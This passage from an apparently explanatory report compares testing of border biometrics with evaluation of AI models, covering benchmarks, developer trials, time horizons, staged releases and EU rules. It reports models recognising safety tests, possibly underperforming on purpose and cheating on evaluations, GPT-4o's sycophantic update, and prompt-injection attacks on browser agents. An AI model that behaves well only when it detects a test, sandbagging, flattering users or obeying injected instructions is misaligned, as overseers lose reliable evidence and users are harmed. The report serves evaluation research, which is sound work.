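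From the six answers, the researchers calculated the chance that four tries at the same prompt would all succeed. If a model gets c of its six answers right, the chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model with five right answers out of six has an 83% chance of succeeding on a single try but only a 33% chance of succeeding on all four, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer. Multiplying the chances for all four versions of a question gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed, with four tries on each version.

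| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt, all right | Sixteen tries across four versions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

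GPT-6.2 Astra made most of its errors on a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time. Asking again does not help with those prompts, just as a second photograph did not help at the badly lit gate. The model therefore gave 16 right answers in a row much more often than the 70% expected from a 97.8% success rate with random errors (0.978^16).

Small changes to the input could greatly affect how often models failed. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three versions produced 11 in 324. A benchmark that included only one of the other three would have missed the problem. Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of wrong answers. In about 8%, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that the researchers had changed.

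These figures overstate how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had answered incorrectly. People are not perfectly consistent either. Four people answered each original question once, using only pen and paper, and got 90.8% right. If errors were independent, someone with that success rate on each of the four versions would get all four right 68% of the time.

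### A setting that changes the score

Anyone who deploys a language model also chooses its reasoning effort, which controls how much text it generates while reasoning before it answers. More effort costs more and takes longer. The scores above come from each model's highest setting, so a company that chooses a lower one to save money is not using the system that was scored. The table shows the chance of 16 right answers at two settings.

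| Model and type of question | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all questions | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, all questions | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, mathematics and symbols | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, pictures | 69.9% | 66.8% |

Changing a match threshold trades one kind of error for another, whereas raising reasoning effort reduces errors but takes more time and money. Both settings carry a similar risk when reused for a different task. An engineer who tested Gemini 4 Carbon at low effort only on picture questions would see almost no loss, and would not expect the larger loss on arithmetic. Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed between low and high effort, so a buyer can't infer one model's sensitivity to effort from another's.

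### Biology at a computer and in a laboratory

Some safety evaluations test whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous work in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares beginners using language models with beginners using only the internet, on written questions and coding exercises. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a rise of about 3.4 times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. On one coding exercise, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without, but on long written virology problems the models made no real difference.

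*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The two groups had similar previous experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale, so unequal groups do not explain the result.

A written answer covers only part of laboratory work, because the beginner also has to pipette accurately, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. The computer test leaves out these skills, just as NIST's boarding simulation left out cases where the camera failed to take a picture.

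The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and tasks. The laboratory trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. With about 76 people in each group, if half of one group completed a task, about 66% of the other would have had to complete it for the difference to be statistically significant. In 2025, someone relying on the computer tests would probably have overestimated how much the models helped beginners. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so someone relying on it today may underestimate the help beginners get.

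### Programmers who were wrong about their own speed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run the best-known trials of AI in people's ordinary work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

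For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, and afterwards they believed it had cut it to 80. In the trial, such a task took 119 minutes with AI. The developers knew their projects well and still got the direction of the effect wrong, so a survey showing that users are satisfied is weak evidence that a tool works.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the first results in February.

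| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, from the original group | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR also considers the results unreliable because of which programmers and tasks were left out. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

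Suppose programmers held back one task in five, and each was like that one, with a saving of 90%. Adding those tasks to the 4% measured among the new recruits gives an average saving per task of

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 90% = 21%

That is an extreme assumption. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reaches a similar figure, 20%, using a different method and values chosen to favour a large speed-up. The travellers whom the cameras missed at US departure gates probably made the match rate look too high, whereas the tasks missing from METR's trial probably made AI look less useful than it was.

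One option METR lists for avoiding the problem is to give everyone the same task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of this kind, in which programmers wrote a web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Participants in this design can't hold back tasks, but the result covers only one small job started from scratch.

### Agents on benchmarks and on real research

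METR also measures an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates how often agents succeed at the work OpenAI's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Working without human help, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied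 widely by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

On these figures, an OpenAI agent succeeds about half the time on tasks of two to four hours. METR's 27 hours is roughly seven to 14 times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds larger gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He estimated the horizons from an index that combines many benchmark scores, not from METR's own measurements. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them.

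His argument is plausible, but the 80% standard exaggerates the gap because researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If a fifth of their requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on all the others to reach 80%. If a tenth were impossible, it would have to succeed on 89% of the others.

Some of the gap at 50% could come from how the horizons are measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same applies to the new tasks, 27 hours could be 12, which is still three times the top of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour band. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that time is an uneven measure of difficulty. In data on 228 tasks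 and 26 models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

Training probably explains much of what remains. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest on the same kinds of task that are easiest to score in tests. Benchmarks therefore tend to test what a model has practised most.

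OpenAI warns that the rise in success rate from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. For example, they may have learned which tasks to do themselves.

### Work that nobody can mark

Border agencies have ground truth in laboratory tests but not at the gate. For language models, even the laboratory's reference answers can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that solved all 99 perfectly would have scored at most 84%. The reviewers chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rest of the benchmark may have fewer errors.

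Some work has no official answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November report that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The standard for both tasks was human opinion, which is slower to collect and easier to dispute than an automatic mark.

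OpenAI uses an AI system to decide whether agents succeeded at tasks in its own research work. Its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), leaves out tasks whose outcome the system could not determine. If the system could not decide on 30 tasks out of 100 and marked 35 of the other 70 as successes, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the agents' success rate without help was less than half the overall rate for such tasks.

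AI's effect on a whole company is even harder to measure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The EU's error rates are also not public, though they do have an agreed definition.

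### Abilities that the tests miss

Models can also do more in use than in a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run). These projects would take a person weeks or months, longer than the agents' measured time horizons suggested they could handle. The projects were unusually well specified, so agents seem to do better than their time horizons suggest on long projects with precise goals, and worse on the mix of vague and awkward tasks a researcher gives them in a normal week.

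*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this unevenness "jaggedness" and proposes measuring a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses. A single score can't show that a model does better on a task involving a compiler than on one involving a crowded key ring.

Part of the problem is expense, because timing experts on a 32-hour task means paying each of them for 32 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 such tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result shows only that its limit is higher than the test can measure.

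Testers can also underestimate a model by running it badly. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 16 out of 16 right in 8.0% of the question families in *Humanity's First Exam* with no reasoning, and in 44.7% at high reasoning effort. The researchers deliberately gave the models no tools. Some of the errors might disappear if a user let a model enlarge a picture or count letters with a short program.

### Models that may recognise a test

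A face matcher compares a photograph from NIST's collection the same way it compares one from an airport, but a capable language model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company, unusually tidy files or a request no customer would make. In published safety tests since 2025, several leading models have written in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. This does not prove that they acted differently, but testers cannot assume they acted as they would in real use.

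Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of real cases, recognises a share r of test cases and behaves well whenever it does. The tester will observe a rate of

(1 − r) × p

If p is 5% and r is 80%, the test shows 1%. A tester who knew r could correct for this, but the model's written reasoning gives only a minimum for r, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. If the reasoning mentioned a test in only 40% of cases, the corrected estimate would be 1.7%, a third of the true rate.

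A model that recognised a test could also deliberately do badly, which would make it look less dangerous than it was. METR checked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped to establish that the model was probably not holding back. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can inflate scores if testers miss it. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR more confidence that its results were not misleading. These checks depend on the developer answering honestly and on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the model's behaviour.

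### Does the comparison with border checks mislead?

A false non-match rate means the same thing at every border gate, because every traveller needs the same decision. But nobody has a list of everything people do with a language model, so evaluators cannot draw a fair sample of uses, and there is no single error rate to estimate.

Field studies of general-purpose AI also go out of date faster than those of border biometrics, and can do so before they are published. CBP's match rate changed by only one percentage point between 2019 and 2024, so a five-year-old figure was still a fair guide. By contrast, if AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. METR's first trial measured tools from early 2025, and by February 2026 METR thought programmers were probably gaining more from AI than the trial had shown.

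The size of the gap also differs. In the US, NIST's simulation and the real gates gave similar error rates once the camera had taken a picture. AI agents' time horizons on benchmarks do not match their record inside OpenAI as closely.

Defenders of the comparison can answer that most of the performance loss at the border came from cameras, lighting, staff and missing records rather than from the matching itself, and that studies of AI show the same kinds of loss from causes outside the model. The beginner in the laboratory had to do the pipetting, programmers kept their best tasks out of the trial, and OpenAI's classifier left out the cases it could not classify. Language models are also not the only systems that tests can underrate, since NIST's boarding simulation probably made the matching software look worse than it was.

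This answer holds for causes outside the model. Anyone who knows how border checks fail would know to ask who dropped out of METR's trial, and could work out whether the result was likely too high or too low. The answer is much weaker when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Staff at a gate may behave differently when an auditor is watching, but the auditor can take readings from the system's logs without telling them. A model receives the test as its input, so the tester can hide it only by making it look like ordinary use.

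Benchmarks also can't measure abilities that nobody has thought to test. A general-purpose model can turn out to have such an ability, whereas the worst surprise with an e-gate would be a high rate of known types of error.

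## Testing before deployment so that the result predicts use

A buyer can find many ordinary causes of failure by running several kinds of test, starting with the cheapest, though nobody can design a test for a fault they haven't imagined. The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory (2022), which staffs the Maryland Test Facility, recommended such an order to Maryland's legislators. It said buyers of face recognition should shortlist suppliers from NIST's algorithm tests, then test the shortlisted systems on volunteers, with images, galleries and a mix of people like those they expect in use, and choose a supplier from the results. It also recommended audits after deployment.

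The laboratory belongs to SAIC, a US government contractor, and its business is testing, so it has an interest in recommending more tests. But the Maryland kiosk test supports the advice, because tests with stored portraits had not revealed the fault in kiosk B.

### Four stages

A limited live trial fits between the volunteer test and full use.

| Stage | Causes of failure it can reveal | Main costs |
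|---|---|---|
| Stored data | weak or outdated software, false matches between similar people, a badly set threshold | collecting correctly labelled photographs and keeping them secret |
| Volunteers using the whole system | cameras that take no picture, poor lighting or mounting, confusing instructions, slow checks | a mock site, staff and hundreds of volunteers |
| Limited live trial | staff who skip the camera, missing records, local lighting, hurried travellers, queues | a second check of every traveller, and observers |
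| Wider use with stopping rules | bad individual sites, drift, rarer errors | permanent monitoring, and disruption whenever a site stops |

The photographs for the first stage must stay secret, as NIST's do. They can also go out of date. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, for example, existing collections contained few masked faces. The Maryland laboratory photographed masked volunteers in 2020 and found that masks reduced accuracy more for people with darker skin.

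The second stage has to include people who don't use the system as its designers intended. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* lists exceptions that e-gate operators must handle, including children, travellers with disabilities, passports placed wrongly on the reader and people who follow someone else through the gate. A tester could turn each of these into a script for volunteers. Testers should also try each camera with the software it will be paired with at the border.

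In the live trial, an officer should check every passport before seeing the machine's answer. The operator can then compare the machine's decisions with the officers' decisions, although officers also make mistakes. Passport officers in Sydney accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs. The trial should include the sites that look hardest, not only those that volunteer.

Wider use should depend on results. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) expanded in stages, but each stage was tied to a date. A stopping rule specifies the measure, the limit, who can halt the system and the manual process that would replace it. The EU's power to suspend biometric checks when queues grew too long was a stopping rule for waiting times.

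### Decisions to take before the first test

At every stage, testers should count everyone the system ought to serve. At a departure gate this is every in-scope passenger who boards, and in a volunteer test it is everyone who walks up to the camera.

The buyer should also check that the version tested is the version it will receive, because suppliers update their algorithms often. If the camera, threshold or software changes after the test, the buyer needs to repeat at least the stored-data stage.

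Pass marks are useful only if the buyer fixes them before seeing the results. After the 2019 test of US departure gates, officials added a new rating and later dropped the capture target that the system had missed. They had reasons for these changes, but a supplier or agency can find reasons to accept almost any result.

Limits on how much error rates may differ between groups need particular care. The Maryland laboratory warns that one group's error rate can be 10 to 100 times another's even when the difference is tiny. For example, 0.1% is 100 times 0.001%, but the gap affects only about one more person in 1,000. The laboratory says policymakers must decide when a difference is unfair, because no statistical formula can determine this.

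Operators should publish results for each site and show the worst sites beside the average, because an average can hide a gap as wide as the one between Miami and Boston in the 2017 pilot.

When few travellers are tested at each site, the worst site's result may also be due to chance. Suppose 40 identical gates each fail for 2% of travellers, and a tester checks 100 people at each. Nearly half the time, at least one gate will have six or more failures. The operator should publish the number of travellers tested at each gate with its failure rate, and test the worst gate again before replacing its equipment.

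### How many trials a test needs

If n independent trials, such as attempts by volunteers carrying borrowed passports, produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so p is about 3/n.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Where such a rate matters |
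|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | the EU's limit for false non-matches of faces in the EES |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | the EU's false match rate for faces |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | the rate that access control systems conventionally allow |

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. The next table shows the chance that a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, passes each of three tests of different sizes. All three give the same assurance that the rate is below 1%.

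| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 76% |

When a buyer tests several suppliers' systems, the best result may be partly luck. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of no failures in 300 attempts. If the buyer tests ten such systems, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the buyer would probably choose it. The chosen system therefore needs another test with new people, which the live trial can provide.

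These numbers also determine which error each stage can measure. If each volunteer gives two hours, a test with 300 volunteers takes 600 hours of their time, and one with 6,000 takes 12,000. In a live trial, an officer who spends 30 seconds rechecking each traveller could recheck 30,000 people in 250 hours. But a live trial includes almost no impostors, so it can measure false rejections much better than false acceptances.

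### Using the same people or prompts again

Testers often save money by having each volunteer walk through several times, or by running each prompt (the text given to a language model) repeatedly. These trials are not independent, because someone too short for the camera will probably fail every time and someone who passes once will probably pass again.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

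effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person or prompt, and ρ measures how alike the repeated results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). Each test below has 300 trials and no failures.

| Trials | ρ | Effective sample | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people, once each | – | 300 | 1% |
| 100 people, three times each | 0.5 | 150 | 2% |
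| 30 prompts, ten times each | 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 30 prompts, ten times each | 1 | 30 | 10% |

A test run with no errors can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate ρ from earlier tests or assume the worst case. For a language model, the worst case can be close to the truth, since most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in *Humanity's First Exam* came from a few prompts. Repeating prompts is still the right way to measure consistency, but testers need more distinct prompts to estimate how often the model fails on new ones.

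False matches raise the same issue. The 575 volunteers in the 2022 Maryland Rally could make 165,025 pairs of different people. If none of these pairs matched and all were independent, the false match rate would be below 0.002%. But each volunteer appears in 574 pairs, and only 287 pairs can be formed without using anyone twice. With no matches among those 287, the upper bound would be about 1%. The true bound lies somewhere between these two figures, as does the EU's limit of 0.05%. Supporting that limit with completely separate pairs would take 6,000 pairs with no matches, and therefore 12,000 volunteers. This is why testers measure false matches mainly on large collections of stored photographs.

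### One AI agent in four stages

Suppose an airline receives 50,000 requests a month for refunds and new bookings, and wants an AI agent to handle them. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the booking and makes the payment or change. The airline decides beforehand that fewer than 1% of requests may result in a wrong payment.

For the first stage, the airline draws 1,050 past requests at random, each from a different customer, and has two employees agree on the right outcome for each. The sample must include confused messages and messages in unexpected languages. The airline keeps the model, its reasoning effort, its instructions and its software tools the same throughout the test, and will repeat the test if any of them later changes. The agent passes if it makes no more than five wrong payments. This stage can show whether the agent misreads the refund rules, but not whether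 customers misunderstand its questions.

Next, 300 volunteers act as customers on their own phones, using a copy of the booking system. Some send a blurred photograph of a ticket or change their minds halfway. Testers also hide instructions in attached documents to see whether the agent follows them, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose 24 volunteers give up, the agent passes 36 volunteers to an employee, and it completes requests for the other 240, 233 of them correctly. The agent is then right on 97% of the requests it completes, but it serves only 78% of all the volunteers correctly by itself. Because a model may recognise the copy as a test, good behaviour here is weaker evidence than good behaviour in real use.

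In the live trial, the agent handles 2% of requests, or 1,000 a month, and an employee approves each payment. The airline now sees real customers and can check whether employees read the agent's proposals before approving them, for example by asking employees to decide some cases before the proposal appears.

The trial is much less informative about rare harms. Suppose the agent sends one passenger's passport details to another once in every 10,000 requests. A month's trial would have a 9.5% chance of catching this, but at full volume it would happen about five times a month. A month without a leak would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow up to 150 leaks a month in full use. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the airline would need 30,000 requests without a leak, which would take 30 months at 2% of traffic or 18 days at full traffic.

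Rare, severe errors add to the problem. If 0.5% of requests lead to a wrong payment of $200, the average loss is $1 per request. An error that happens once in 100,000 requests and costs $5 million adds $50 per request, but the trial has a 1% chance of including it. If the trial misses it, the agent's average loss will be underestimated by a factor of about fifty.

Some harms also depend on scale. Criminals have little reason to study an agent that serves 1,000 people, but more reason once it handles every refund. A wording that tricks one copy of the agent may trick all of them, so many failures could happen at once. Meanwhile, the employee's approval prevents harms the agent would otherwise cause.

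The airline can limit the damage more easily than it can measure such rates. It could cap the size of payments, deny the agent access to passport details and keep every change reversible for a day. In wider use, the airline should stop the agent after one confirmed leak of personal data. For wrong payments, it could pause the agent after 13 errors in a batch of 1,000 requests. At the normal error rate of 0.5%, a batch would reach 13 errors by chance about once in 500 batches. If the rate rose to 1.5%, the first batch would reach that limit about 73% of the time.

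### How AI laboratories stage their releases

AI laboratories have released models in stages since at least 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, partly so it could watch for misuse of the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones. More recent releases have limited the number of users. In August 2025, Anthropic opened Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, to 1,000 paying subscribers.

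Anthropic had first run 123 attacks, grouped into 29 scenarios, that used text on a page or in an email to try to take control of the agent. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. If the 123 attacks were independent, the true rate with the defences would be between about 6% and 18% for attacks of this kind. Attacks within a scenario are probably similar, and if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.5, the range widens to roughly 2% to 20%. Neither range measures how likely an ordinary user is to encounter an attack, which the pilot could begin to show.

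A limited release can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after good results from tests on stored prompts and from a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The following month OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, and to offer an optional early trial to users who want to give feedback.

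More users in the trial would not have helped much, because people may approve of answers that flatter them. The expert testers' doubts were a better warning, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to stop the release in response.

### The EU agencies' plan

Europe has no public body that tests biometric systems on NIST's scale. In the policy brief of March 2026, eu-LISA, the Commission, Europol and Frontex propose to build one, starting with a shared collection of biometric data. A testing platform would follow, which at first would test only algorithms that suppliers submit. Tests of whole systems, with volunteers or at real borders, would come later.

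The agencies put algorithm tests first because they are cheaper and easier to repeat. The platform would cost money to set up but little to run. The brief gives no budget for either phase.

Even the first phase faces a legal obstacle, because EU law generally allows authorities to use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. The agencies prefer to use records already in the EU's databases, and say that legislators may have to change the rules first. Asking travellers for consent at the border could produce good data, but it would slow the queues further. According to the brief, computer-generated faces are not yet good enough to replace real ones for measuring accuracy.

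eu-LISA and the Commission's research centre have run such a test once, before the EES started, when they tried its matching service on close to 500,000 real records from the EU's visa database. That is enough to detect very rare errors, but the database covers only people who applied for visas, while the EES also registers visitors who don't need one, such as Americans and Britons. The brief does not report the error rates.

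Starting with stored data makes sense for comparing suppliers, but it would have done little about the queues of 2026, because matching errors caused few of the delays. Germany already has some of the testing capacity that the agencies are postponing. Its Biometrics Evaluation Centre has tested complete e-gates and fingerprint scanners for accuracy and ease of use since 2021, though the results of such national tests generally go unpublished. Publishing them could help other countries well before an EU platform is ready.

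### Testing duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to test them before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The test data must represent the people and places the system will serve. The duties for high-risk uses such as biometrics and border control were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the main reason was that the technical standards were late.

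Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy.

The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) classify border checks as high-risk or not according to their purpose.

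| System | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| E-gate that compares a face with the passport chip | verification, outside the high-risk category for remote biometric identification |
| The same e-gate, if it also searches a criminal database | remote biometric identification, high-risk |
| Live face recognition at a crossing point that searches connected databases | high-risk border use |
| Software that checks whether a passport is genuine | outside the high-risk category for identifying people at borders |

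The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, gives the same answers for the last two. The classification of the ordinary e-gate is less clear. The border category excludes "verification of travel documents", but that passage of the draft does not specify whether this includes comparing the holder's face with the chip. The draft adds that checks on the person, such as confirming that a live face is in front of the camera, may be high-risk. One of the most common uses of face recognition at European airports could therefore be at least partly exempt from the testing duties.

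The Act also allows live trials of high-risk systems before they go on sale. This option already covered uses such as border control, and the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, extends it to AI built into regulated products. The original Act limited a trial to six months, extendable once by another six. E-gates with 500 users a day, as at Frankfurt in 2012, would reach 30,000 people in two months, so six months is enough to measure false rejections.

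The duties started earlier for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission has not yet requested standards for such models and instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice.

Systems already in use have the longest deadlines. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The original Act applied that date to such systems already on the market. AI components of the EU's large shared databases have until 31 December 2030 if they entered service before 2 August 2027, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The EES is one of these databases, so its matching service may run for more than five years before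 the AI Act's requirements apply to it. Until then, the EES's own rules govern its accuracy.
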